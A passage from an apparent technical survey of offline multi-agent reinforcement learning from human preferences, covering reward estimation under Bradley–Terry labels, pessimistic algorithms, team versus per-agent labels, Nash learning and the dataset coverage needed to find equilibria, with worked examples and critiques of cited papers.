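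Searching for Nash equilibria avoids this problem. The size of the Nash gap still depends on the reward scales, because the gap adds up the agents' possible gains, each measured in that agent's own units. A team with a single reward and a single label per comparison has only one scale.

### When the best-fitting reward misleads

The theory of MARLHF builds on results for one agent. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear, θ·φ(s, a), where φ lists d known features of the state and action. They show that, with M comparisons, the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ has an error of about √(d/M), but only in the directions that the comparisons measure, which depend on the covariance matrix of the feature differences. They also show that a policy that maximises the estimated reward can remain bad however many comparisons are collected.

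The counterexample has a single decision with four possible actions, which can be pictured as soups with or without onions and with or without salt. Onions lower the reward by 1 and salt raises it by 0.1, so the best choice is a salted soup without onions, worth 0.1. Of the M comparisons, M − 1 are between onion soups with and without salt. The remaining one is between unsalted soups with and without onions. The best soup does not appear in the data, but the learner can work out its reward by adding the effects of the two ingredients.

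The one label about onions is wrong 27% of the time. When it is wrong, the best-fitting reward gives onions a positive weight, and the learner makes a salted onion soup worth −0.9. More comparisons about salt do nothing to correct this, so the average loss stays near 0.27. (Zhu and colleagues prove the weaker claim that it is at least 0.1.)

Their pessimistic version keeps a whole region Θ of parameters around the estimate, large enough to contain the true ones with high probability. It scores each policy by the worst case in that region,

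$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathbb{E}_s\big[\theta \cdot (\phi(s, \pi(s)) - v)\big],$$

and chooses the policy with the highest score. The reference vector v is there because comparisons never measure whatever all the actions have in common. Without a reference, uncertainty about that common part could swamp everything else. In the example, v is zero, which corresponds to the soup with neither ingredient. Relative to this soup, onions might be very bad, since a single label is little evidence. The effect of salt is well measured, so with enough data the learner adds salt and leaves out the onions. Its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

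The result depends on the reference v more than one would expect from the theorem. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data. In their example, that is the unsalted onion soup, which appears in all M comparisons. Relative to that soup, leaving out the onions is the uncertain change, so the pessimistic learner keeps them and loses about 1 every time, even when the label about onions is correct. The theorem still holds, but its error bound is too large to be useful when the data contain little information about how the best action compares with v. Pessimism only protects the learner from doing worse than its reference, which may itself be poor.

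### Guarantees for general reward functions

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to reward functions that need not be linear or even divide into steps. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, first finds the reward function with the highest likelihood. It then collects every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of that one into a set 𝓡. Finally, it chooses the policy

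$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[r(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)] \Big),$$

where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference distribution of trajectories. To see why the second term is needed, suppose that two reward functions, A and B, fit the labels equally well, and that the reference is the recorded behaviour.

| | Value under A | Value under B | Lowest value | Lowest lead over the reference |
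|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded behaviour** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Policy 1** | 5 | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| **Policy 2** | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

Policy 2 has the highest worst-case value, but it is worse than the recorded behaviour if A is right. Policy 1 is better than the recorded behaviour by 1 under either function. Since the labels contain information only about differences, the quantity to maximise is a policy's lead over the recorded behaviour.

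If the true reward function is among the candidates, then with high probability FREEHAND falls short of a target policy by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{c\, C^2 \kappa^2 \log(N/\delta)}{M}}.$$

Here c is a constant, N measures the size of the family of reward functions, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The coefficient C is small if the recorded comparisons determine how the target policy compares with the reference. It is zero if the target policy and the reference are the same, so a learner that uses the recorded behaviour as its reference is very likely to do at least as well as that behaviour.

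The factor κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of σ over the possible leads. If total rewards range from 0 to 5, κ is about 150, and if they range from 0 to 10, it is about 22,000. The number of comparisons required grows with κ². Large leads require more comparisons because the trajectory that is ahead is preferred in nearly every label, so the labels contain almost no information about the size of the lead. In Overcooked, where totals reach 100 points, the bound would be useless unless the rewards were rescaled.

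Zhan and colleagues also prove that learning from comparisons requires better data than learning from recorded rewards. Consider recordings of two steps, with a choice of x or x′ and then a choice of y or y′. The dataset contains only (x, y′) and (x′, y), and raters split evenly between them. This means x beats x′ by as much as y beats y′, but that amount could be +1, which makes (x, y) the best trajectory, or −1, which makes (x′, y′) the best. Recorded rewards would show which is true, because each choice appears in half of the recordings, but no number of comparison labels on these pairs can. In the worst case, the data must therefore cover the target policy's whole trajectories, which can be exponentially harder than covering its individual steps. If each of ten steps is twice as likely under the target policy as in the data, a whole trajectory can be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Structure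 in the reward, such as linearity, can make this requirement much less severe.

The planning step in FREEHAND is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version that replaces the set 𝓡 with a penalty on reward functions that fit the labels badly.

### Fewer labels, and credit for single steps

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) aims to make better use of scarce labels in offline preference learning with one agent by choosing which trajectories a person should compare. It trains several reward functions and a value function for each, then picks the pair of trajectories whose relative value differs most across the value functions. This avoids using labels to learn parts of the reward that don't affect the best policy. The paper reports good results on simulated robot tasks with as few as ten comparisons. Because the labels in MARLHF are fixed, this method could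 help only when assembling the dataset.

Other methods work with fixed labels. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) learns a model of the environment, uses it to generate new pairs of trajectories and labels them with the current reward model. It keeps only labels on which an ensemble of reward models is confident and largely agrees. These labels can stabilize training, but they contain no new information about what people want, and an error shared by all the models would pass the filter. LEASE matches its baseline with fewer human labels on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks. This is weak evidence that its rewards are accurate, because agents can earn high returns on D4RL even with incorrect rewards, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

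Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, first use the unlabelled recordings to learn features that summarise which states and actions tend to follow which others. If the reward is linear in these features, the labels only have to determine a vector of a few hundred numbers, and every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. They report needing substantially fewer labels than earlier methods. They also set the temperature equal to the length of the compared segments, which turns total rewards into averages per step and shows how freely researchers choose the scale.

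A separate difficulty is how the fitted model spreads credit over the steps. In a task where a robot closes a box, Gao and colleagues found that the learned reward was almost flat within each segment, while the true reward varied widely. They argue that the loss stops separating two trajectories once the better one has the higher total. This isn't quite right, because the gradient at a lead of 1 is still about half as large as at a lead of 0. A simpler explanation is that the loss depends only on each trajectory's total reward, so flat and uneven rewards can fit equally well, and the network and its training determine the shape. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* supports this explanation, because the same loss there produced rewards that were "sparse and spiky" and needed smoothing over time.

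Gao and colleagues address this by weighting each step by its similarity to the nearest step in an expert demonstration. The model then compares weighted sums of rewards instead of plain totals. With one demonstration and 100 labels, success at closing the box rose from 1.6% to 46.8%. Average success across their eight robot tasks was 62% with the weights and 45% without them. With 200 labels, the averages were 69% and 42%. The plain reward model gained nothing from twice as many labels, although results varied considerably between training runs. The comparison favours the weighted method because only that method had a demonstration. The improvement probably comes from this extra information, since reweighting alone cannot add information to the labels.

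### When labels do not follow total reward

All the guarantees above assume that people judge by total reward. Suppose one short recording ends with a cook carrying a finished soup one step from the counter, and another shows a cook standing idle. Both totals are zero, so the model predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the first because they take into account what is likely to happen next.

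Zhan and colleagues analyse an alternative model for comparisons of single actions, in which the probability of preferring one action depends on the difference in Q\*, the action-value function for an agent that acts optimally afterwards. Under this model, carrying the soup has the higher value. Maximum likelihood on such labels gives a policy without computing a reward, because the learner can take the action with the highest estimated value. The number of labels required depends on how much difference a single action can make, rather than on how large total rewards can be. But fitting the wrong one of the two models would give a systematically wrong estimate, and people may not judge by either quantity. Gao and colleagues cite psychological evidence that judgements often rest on a few decisive moments.

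Another assumption is that preferences are transitive. If recording A usually beats B and B usually beats C, their total rewards must fall in that order, so A must usually beat C. Groups of people can violate this even if each person is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the recordings A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. If a random rater labels each comparison, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The best-fitting reward gives all three recordings the same total and predicts an even split for every pair.

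Disagreement among raters is a problem even without such cycles. If 70% of raters always prefer A and the other 30% always prefer B, the model fits a reward for A that is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the reward for B. A single rater who chose A 70% of the time would give the same estimate. The model treats disagreement as noise, and maximising the fitted reward disregards the minority's preference.

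It is harder to establish how serious this is in practice. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* cites the roughly 70% accuracy of reward models for language models as a sign that Bradley–Terry fits poorly. But accuracy could be about this low even if Bradley–Terry held exactly. If the rewards in every comparison differed by 1, the true reward function would predict only 73% of the labels. Better evidence comes from the paper's comparison of a Bradley–Terry reward model with a model that reads both responses together and predicts the winner directly. Trained on the same data, the second model was more accurate on reasoning questions (94.8% against 87.8% when both were built on the larger of two language models) and about equally accurate on the rest. However, reading two answers side by side may make errors easier to spot, so the improvement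 need not come from intransitive preferences.

### Nash learning from human feedback

If no reward function fits, a learner can work with the preference probabilities directly. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ as the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers response y to response y′, which allows preferences to be cyclic and raters to disagree. The learner can then no longer maximise a total reward, because each response may lose to another.

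Nash learning from human feedback treats the choice of a policy as a game between two policies. Each produces a response, and its payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its response to the other's. The two payoffs add up to 1, so the game is strictly competitive. By symmetry, a policy that is part of a Nash equilibrium wins at least half the time on average against every rival. In the cycle above, this policy chooses A, B and C with equal probability. Against a rival that always chooses A, its probability of winning is one half when it picks A, one third when it picks B and two thirds when it picks C, which averages one half.

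Nash learning and MARLHF both involve Nash equilibria, but they are different problems. The two players in Nash learning are candidate versions of one policy, and only one of them ever has to act, for example as a language model that answers questions. In MARLHF, all n agents act together. The Nash gap in MARLHF is also a difference between total rewards, so it is undefined without a reward function. Still, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that learning from general preferences can be reduced to finding a restricted kind of Nash equilibrium in a multi-agent problem with numerical rewards.

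The two problems also share a difficulty when the data are fixed. If people are available to compare any two responses, the method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* can use their choices directly, without fitting a preference model, but an offline learner has to fit one. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* gives a pessimistic algorithm that considers every preference function close to the best-fitting one and chooses the policy that does best against the worst combination of preference function and rival policy. Its guarantee requires data that cover the equilibrium policy paired with every possible rival. This is hard to satisfy for language models, because responses are long and policies can differ enormously. During training, the probability of a response can grow by an average factor of more than e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

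## Whose behaviour a label judges

With several agents, a rater can judge the whole team, each agent separately, or which agent contributed more. The choice matters for *credit assignment*, the problem of working out whose actions were responsible for a success or failure.

### Three verdicts on one episode

Suppose that a rater watches two short recordings from the Overcooked kitchen.

- Recording A: cook 1 puts three onions in the pot and then stands still. Cook 2 fetches a dish, fills it and serves the soup.
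- Recording B: cook 1 puts three onions in the pot, fetches a dish and fills it. Cook 2 stands in front of the serving counter the whole time, so nobody serves any soup.

| Label | Verdict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | A is better | Which cook made the difference |
| **Per agent** | Cook 1 did better in B, cook 2 did better in A | Which recording was better overall |
| **Between agents** | In B, cook 1 contributed more than cook 2 | Whether B went well |

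A learner with only the team label may credit cook 1 for standing still, since that happened in the better recording. The per-agent labels prevent this mistake, but a learner with just those labels could not tell that only A produced a soup. A between-agent label for A would be hard to give, because the soup required both the onions and the serving.

None of these labels directly measures what caused the soup. To find the cause, the learner needs recordings in which only one cook's behaviour changes. If cook 2 blocks the counter in a third recording while cook 1 acts as in A, a team label that favours A over that recording is enough to credit cook 2's behaviour in A.

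Per-agent labels can also mean two different things, though they look identical in a dataset. In the theory of MARLHF, cook 1's label shows which recording is better for cook 1. Both cooks earn from the soup, so both labels would favour A. In most of the practical work, the label shows how well cook 1 did its part, so it favours B.

### Learning credit from team labels

Zhu and colleagues try to recover each agent's share from team labels alone. Their reward model is a cascade of transformers, neural networks that weigh each part of their input in the light of the rest. It models how steps depend on one another over time and how agents depend on one another. Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, write this model and several simpler ones in a common form, roughly

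$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} w_t \, A\big(\rho(z_{1,t}, a_{1,t}), \dots, \rho(z_{n,t}, a_{n,t})\big).$$

Here ρ scores one agent's observation and action, A combines the agents' scores, and $w_t$ is the weight of step t. The simplest model averages the scores and weights all steps equally. Zhu and colleagues use transformers to compute the combination and the weights.

The labels still constrain only the total G. If cook 2 serves well alongside many different behaviours of cook 1, the model can learn to credit the serving. If cook 2's good serving always occurs with the same behaviour of cook 1, the way the model divides credit between them depends on the network rather than on the evidence.

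Zhu and colleagues report that their reconstructed reward closely resembles the one experts designed. Kou and colleagues plotted the same model's rewards against the true ones for a StarCraft battle and concluded that it had failed to reconstruct them. They had deliberately mixed good and bad agents in the same recording, which makes credit harder to assign. A mismatch between individual rewards may also be harmless, since the labels do not determine how a total is divided over steps. Comparing the resulting policies is more informative. In one battle, ICQ earned an average return of 13.9 with the true rewards and 0.6 with this reward model, but it did better with the model on five of 24 datasets.

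### Comparing agents with each other

*DPM*, by Kang and colleagues, uses comparisons between agents as well as between trajectories, and gets the labels from a language model. According to Kou and colleagues, GPT-4o ranks the agents' actions at every step.

The Bradley–Terry model extends to such labels if we replace the difference between two trajectories' returns with the difference between two agents' rewards, $r_i(s_t, a_t) - r_j(s_t, a_t)$. This puts the agents' rewards on a common scale, which separate labels for each agent cannot do. But adding the same amount to every agent's reward at a step leaves the rankings unchanged, so they cannot show whether the team did well. That information has to come from comparisons between trajectories.

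Ranking agents at every step takes many labels. For two recordings of T steps with n agents, Kou and colleagues count 2T × n(n−1)/2 comparisons. With five agents and 50 steps, that is 1,000 comparisons, whereas giving each agent one label takes five labels. The count overstates the work if the language model ranks all five agents at once, but it still has to produce 100 rankings.

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*. If one agent gives directions and another walks, it may make no sense to ask which contributed more. They also make this objection to the paper by Zhang and colleagues, but they are mistaken, because the labels in that paper compare two trajectories for the same agent, as Mu and colleagues' own labels do.

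Kang and colleagues present DPM as a way to turn sparse rewards into dense ones and report significant improvements in StarCraft. A language model can rank agents in old recordings as easily as in new ones, so an offline learner could also use these rankings as labels.

### A verdict for each agent

Kou and colleagues' method, AMADPO, learns offline from pairs that each have one label for the team and one for each agent. They illustrate the need for both kinds of label with a team of five StarCraft units, some controlled by a medium-quality policy and the rest by a poor one.

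| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recording 1 (preferred for the team)** | medium | poor | medium | medium | poor |
| **Recording 2** | poor | medium | poor | poor | medium |

A learner that imitates all of recording 1 copies two poor policies. Per-agent labels let it learn from units 2 and 5 in the other recording. AMADPO fits a scoring model to 500 labelled pairs, uses it to label 3,000 more, and gives better-scoring agents more weight when training the policies.

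Its average return was higher than that of ICQ with the true rewards on 19 of the 24 datasets. The per-agent labels help explain this result. A script assigns them based on which policy controlled each unit, so the better policy gets the favourable label even if its unit played badly in that recording. Neither the team reward nor a human rater would supply that information. Some of the published scores are also doubtful, because behaviour cloning has identical means and spreads in two different battles, on both the low-quality and the medium-quality data.

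Mu and colleagues' method, MAGPIE, uses only per-agent labels. Each agent i has its own evaluator, which compares pairs of short segments, and its own reward model $\hat r_i$, which takes the state and the joint action as input. The team reward is a function $F(\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_n)$ that increases with each agent's reward. In practice, F is a sum, and QMIX trains the policies on this team reward. An earlier version of MAGPIE appeared at the 2025 China Automation Congress.

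Unlike AMADPO, MAGPIE interacts with the environment. At regular intervals it samples 300 new pairs of segments per agent, gets labels for them from the evaluators, updates the reward models and recalculates the rewards of all stored steps. An offline learner could fit the same reward models once, but it could not get labels for the situations its new policies lead to.

### When improvement by single agents reaches an equilibrium

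Mu and colleagues argue that per-agent preferences can lead a team to a Nash equilibrium. They consider an idealised procedure:

1. Start with any joint policy.
2. Pick an agent and an alternative policy for it, and leave the other agents' policies unchanged.
3. Record a segment with the old policy and one with the alternative. If the agent's evaluator prefers the second segment, adopt the alternative.
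4. Stop when no evaluator prefers any alternative for its agent.

The argument assumes that the team has one true reward function, and that an evaluator prefers the new segment exactly when the change raises the team's expected return. Every accepted change therefore raises that return, so the procedure never repeats a joint policy and must stop if there are finitely many policies. When it stops, no agent can raise the team's expected return by changing only its own policy, so the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium.

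The shared reward is essential. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ.

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1 shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose each player has an evaluator who accurately judges what is good for that player. If both players show heads, player 2 gains by switching to tails. Player 1 then gains by switching to tails, player 2 by returning to heads, and player 1 by returning to heads. This brings them back to where they started, so the procedure never ends. No shared reward could fit these preferences, because it would have to rise at each of the four switches and still end at its original value.

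In this game's only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability, so a finite list of deterministic policies does not include it. Mu and colleagues overlook this when they cite Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium but not a deterministic one. The error is harmless when the players share a reward and the state is fully observed, because the best deterministic joint policy is then an equilibrium.

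The agents' interests need not be identical, however. In the game of the two cooks at the passage, each prefers to go first, yet the procedure stops as soon as one goes and the other waits. An invented team reward of 1 whenever exactly one cook goes would rise whenever a cook gained by changing their own choice. Game theorists call a game with such a common quantity a potential game. MAGPIE's argument extends to potential games, but not to all general-sum games, which the theory of MARLHF addresses.

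Even in a cooperative game, the assumption about evaluators is very strong. It requires a comparison of two recordings to reveal which policy has the higher *expected* return, but in a random environment the better policy will sometimes produce the worse recording. The equilibrium may also be a bad one. Mu and colleagues write that aligned preferences drive the system "toward globally optimal joint policies", but their proof establishes only that no single agent can improve the outcome by changing its own policy. The team whose cooks both make tomato soup, worth a tenth of onion soup, would stop learning at once because neither cook could do better by switching alone.

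### From the argument to the summed reward

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is impractical because it needs infinitely long segments and a query for every possible change. For the actual algorithm, they prove that a joint policy which maximises the sum of the learned rewards is a Nash equilibrium for the true team reward. The proof also assumes that when one agent improves its own reward, the others together lose less than it gains. Matching pennies violates this assumption too, because one player gains exactly what the other loses. The sum is therefore always zero, and every joint policy maximises it.

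The proof also requires more of the learned rewards than the theorem states. The theorem requires only that each reward model rank segments as its evaluator does, but the sum of the rewards also depends on their scales. Suppose a change raises agent 1's true reward by 2 and lowers agent 2's by 1, so the true sum rises by 1. If agent 2's learned reward is three times its true reward, the learned sum falls by 1 and the maximiser rejects the change. The rankings are all still correct, so MAGPIE's noise-free labels cannot reveal the error.

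Another theorem covers errors in the reward models. If every learned reward is within e of the truth, up to a scale and a constant that are the same for all agents, then no agent can gain more than

$$\frac{2ne}{1-\gamma}$$

by deviating from an equilibrium of the learned game. With three agents and the discount factor of 0.99 that Mu and colleagues use, this is 600e, so an error of 0.01 per step allows a gain of 6.

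The theorem assumes that e shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of comparisons. But the preceding result bounds the *squared* error, at best in proportion to 1/√M, so the bound on the error itself shrinks at best like 1/M^(1/4). At that rate, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four. The preceding result also bounds only an average over the data, whereas the theorem needs a bound that holds in every state and for every joint action.

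### What MAGPIE's experiments compare

Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on four simulated tasks, with QMIX trained on the true reward as the benchmark.

- In Simple-Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding.
- In Simple-Speaker-Listener, one agent knows the target landmark and sends a signal, and the other has to go there.
- In Simple-Reference, two agents with incomplete information have to reach their target landmarks.
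- On a phone production line, three agents set the speed of one stage each for 250 steps. The team earns a reward for finished work and pays for energy and overflowing queues.

Training ran for one or three million environment steps, and the evaluators compared segments of 3 to 20 steps. Over five runs per task, MAGPIE's learning curves ended close to those of QMIX. In Simple-Spread, MAGPIE learned a little more slowly and finished slightly lower, and the results stayed close with up to six agents. Mu and colleagues published the returns only as curves, so the exact gap is not available. Fitting the reward models added little to the training time, which was 15.4 hours for both methods in Simple-Spread.

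These results show that the pipeline can turn comparisons into a usable reward, but the comparisons came from hand-written rules that closely resemble the true rewards. In Simple-Spread, the rule scores distance to the landmarks and subtracts a penalty for collisions, as the task's reward does. On the production line, the first agent's rule includes the completion rate of the whole line and overflow at the next stage. Anyone who can write these rules could probably write a reward function, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

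Mu and colleagues also report that MAGPIE beats two methods that use team labels, including Zhu and colleagues' reward model. To imitate an overwhelmed human rater, Mu and colleagues replaced the team label with a random one whenever the agents' labels conflicted. If three agents' labels were independent and evenly split, they would conflict for 75% of pairs. The experiment therefore shows that clean per-agent labels are better than badly corrupted team labels. A fairer test would have taken the team labels from the true team reward.

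### Where the labels come from

Most studies simulate the rater with a hidden reward, as Zhang and colleagues did for all their labels and Kou and colleagues did for their team labels. Researchers can then easily produce any number of labels and check the result against the true reward, but a simulated rater never overlooks an agent in the corner of the screen, as a person might.

*Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks trajectories by the observed reward for the whole episode, on the grounds that comparisons are more robust than fitting a model to noisy episode rewards. A language model can help with the ranking if the trajectories have features that can be described in words. The method learns by interacting with the environment, so it doesn't address the offline problem.

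Rules are useful when there is no reward function to hide from the learner, but someone has to write them for every role. Language models do part of this work. *O-MAPL*, which learns offline from team labels, uses both rules and language models. A language model that takes only text needs a written description of the game, and Kou and colleagues list the detailed descriptions that DPM requires for each environment among its main drawbacks.

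The clearest comparison of label sources involves a single agent. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini model the first, middle and last frames of each recording of a simulated robot arm. Gemini labelled 10,000 pairs of recordings in about ten hours. Across four tasks, policies trained on these labels succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 78% for labels from an oracle and 52% for behaviour cloning. Gemini's labels therefore gave about two thirds of the oracle's improvement over behaviour cloning. The two sources were about equal for sliding a plate, but for sweeping a puck into a hole, success was 66% with Gemini's labels and 84% with the oracle's. Judging several agents is harder, since three still frames may not show who blocked whom.

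None of the main offline multi-agent studies used human raters. Zhang and colleagues, Kou and colleagues and *O-MAPL* all used labels from formulas, scripts or language models. A lesser-known study may have used people.

This matters for the choice between kinds of label, because the case for per-agent labels depends largely on what raters find difficult. Mu and colleagues argue that judging a whole team at once overwhelms a rater, which is plausible for a battle with ten units. But judging one agent can be difficult too. To decide how well cook 1 did in recording B, a rater has to notice that cook 2 was in the way and consider what cook 1 could have done about it. Neither Mu and colleagues nor Kou and colleagues measured how reliably people make either judgement.

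## What the dataset must cover

*Coverage* conditions specify which behaviour a dataset must contain for a learner to find a good joint policy. For example, if every recording from the passage shows cook 1 going and cook 2 waiting, the learner cannot establish that this is an equilibrium, however many labels it has.

### Three kinds of coverage

A dataset covers a policy if everything the policy might do would eventually turn up in the recordings. More precisely, if the policy can reach state s at step h and take joint action a there, the behaviour policy must also do so with a probability above zero. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, distinguish three conditions for games with two players, which extend to n agents as follows:

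- **Single-policy coverage:** the data cover a Nash equilibrium π\*.
- **Unilateral coverage:** the data cover π\* and every joint policy $(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})$ in which one agent changes its policy and the others keep to the equilibrium.
- **Uniform coverage:** the data cover every joint policy.

At the passage, one equilibrium is for cook 1 to go and cook 2 to wait. Single-policy coverage requires recordings of this joint action. Unilateral coverage also requires recordings of both cooks going and of both waiting. Uniform coverage further requires recordings of cook 1 waiting while cook 2 goes, which can only arise if both cooks switch. The game has other equilibria, but unilateral coverage of any one of them is enough.

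The gap between unilateral and uniform coverage widens as the number of agents grows. Suppose each of n agents has A actions and plays only one of them in equilibrium. Unilateral coverage of a state then requires 1 + n(A − 1) joint actions, since each agent has A − 1 alternatives to its equilibrium action, while uniform coverage requires all Aⁿ.

| Joint actions needed in one state | Passage (2 agents, 2 actions) | Overcooked (2 agents, 6 actions) | 8 agents, 5 actions |
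|---|---|---|---|
| **Single-policy** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Unilateral** | 3 | 11 | 33 |
| **Uniform** | 4 | 36 | 390,625 |

If agents randomise in equilibrium, the dataset must cover more joint actions. If each of the eight agents randomises between two of its five actions, single-policy coverage requires 2⁸ = 256 joint actions and unilateral coverage requires 3,328. In matching pennies, the equilibrium uses all four joint actions, so the three conditions coincide. In a game of several steps, a deviation can also lead to states that the agents never reach in equilibrium. The dataset must then include what happens in those states when the deviating agent takes each of its actions and the others follow their equilibrium policies.

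Some datasets satisfy a condition only barely. Cui and Du measure this with a coefficient, which for n agents becomes

$$C^* = \min_{\pi^*} \max_{i,\, \pi_i,\, h,\, s,\, a} \frac{d_h^{\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}}(s, a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s, a)}.$$

Here $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that policy π visits s and takes a at step h, and μ is the behaviour policy. In a one-step game, a deviation from a deterministic equilibrium might appear in one recording out of 100. A policy that always deviates this way produces it every time, so the ratio for that deviation is 100. If the data must include 33 joint actions, the coefficient is at least 33 even when the recordings are spread evenly over them.

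For two-player zero-sum games with recorded rewards, Cui and Du give an algorithm whose Nash gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{C^*/K}$, where K is the number of recorded episodes. If the coefficient $C^*$ is a hundred times as large, the algorithm may need a hundred times as many episodes to reach the same gap. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) proposes a "clipped" version of the coefficient that may slightly reduce this requirement.

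Unilateral coverage is hard to check in advance because it depends on an equilibrium the learner has not yet found. Recordings of experts are also a poor source of such coverage, since experts who have settled into an equilibrium rarely deviate from it. This is why Zhang and colleagues also include weaker behaviour in their experimental datasets.

### Why covering the equilibrium is not enough

With one agent, single-policy coverage is enough, because a pessimistic learner can do about as well as the optimal policy without knowing how bad the unrecorded alternatives are. This argument fails with several agents, because the Nash gap depends on the reward each agent would get by deviating.

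*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates the failure with two one-step games adapted from Cui and Du. Player 1 chooses a₁ or a₂, and Player 2 chooses b₁ or b₂. The table gives Player 2's reward, and Player 1 receives the negative of that reward.

| Joint action | In the data? | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(a₁, b₁)** | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **(a₂, b₂)** | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
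| **(a₂, b₁)** | No | 1 | 0 |
| **(a₁, b₂)** | No | 0 | 1 |

In game 1, b₁ always earns its player 0.5 more than b₂ does, and a₁ always leaves the opponent with 0.5 less than a₂ does, so the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). In game 2, both advantages are reversed and the equilibrium is (a₂, b₂). The data contain only these two joint actions, so single-policy coverage holds whichever game is real. But the two joint actions earn the same reward, so in both games each label is equally likely to favor either one, and no number of labels can show which game the agents are playing.

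Let p be the probability that the learned policy chooses a₁ and q the probability that it chooses b₁. In game 1, the player who chooses b₁ or b₂ earns 0.5 + (q − p)/2 on average. That player could gain (1 − q)/2 by always choosing b₁, and the opponent could gain (1 − p)/2 by always choosing a₁. The same calculation for game 2 has both players moving the other way, so the two Nash gaps are

$$\mathrm{Gap}_1 = 1 - \frac{p+q}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Gap}_2 = \frac{p+q}{2}.$$

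The gaps add up to 1, so every policy has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of the games. The learner's best option is to hedge, for example by having both players toss fair coins, which gives a gap of 0.5 in each game.

Recorded rewards would not help here, because both recorded joint actions give a reward of 0.5 in both games. Zhang and colleagues also give a general argument that preferences cannot make the problem easier. Anyone with recorded rewards could use the Bradley–Terry model to generate preference labels from them, so an algorithm that found equilibria from labels under single-policy coverage could also find them from rewards. Cui and Du had already shown that this is impossible.

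### In what sense unilateral coverage is necessary

In the example above, the data lack both deviations from each equilibrium. Cui and Du's original example is stricter because only one joint action is missing. In this version, the player who chooses a₁ or a₂ receives the reward in the table, and the opponent receives the negative of that reward.

| Joint action | In the data? | Game 1 | Game 2 |
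|---|---|---|---|
| **(a₁, b₁)** | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **(a₁, b₂)** | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **(a₂, b₂)** | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **(a₂, b₁)** | No | 0 | 1 |

The equilibrium is again (a₁, b₁) in game 1 and (a₂, b₂) in game 2, and the missing joint action differs from each equilibrium in only one player's action. Calculating the best responses shows that the two Nash gaps always add up to at least 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.25 in one of the games, however many recordings the learner has.

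Cui and Du conclude that no coverage condition weaker than unilateral coverage is enough for every game, and that this also holds for turn-based games. They add that there could be other minimal conditions that are neither weaker nor stronger than unilateral coverage.

*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time for zero-sum games with linear features, and proved a lower bound on the error that depends on the dataset. According to Cui and Du, Zhong and colleagues show that learning cannot succeed in every game without unilateral coverage, but do not rule out every weaker condition. Cui and Du's example rules out one such condition, which would allow a single missing deviation.

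All these results concern the worst case, and a particular game may need less coverage. For example, if rewards are known to lie between 0 and 1 and the one recorded joint action gives both agents 1, neither agent can do better, so that joint action is an equilibrium whatever rewards the others give. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far in their proof sketch when they claim that an equilibrium is identifiable only if the data contain all the adjacent actions. A learner with only preference labels would find it harder to reach this conclusion, because it never sees the reward of 1. It could infer that reward from comparisons with a joint action that gives both agents 0, since the difference would be 1, the largest possible.

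Zhang and colleagues list a "necessary and sufficient" condition among their contributions, but their necessity theorem shows only that single-policy coverage is insufficient. The stronger claim, that no weaker condition works for all games, follows from Cui and Du's example and the argument about generating labels from rewards. Sufficiency is proved with an algorithm that uses pessimistic estimates.

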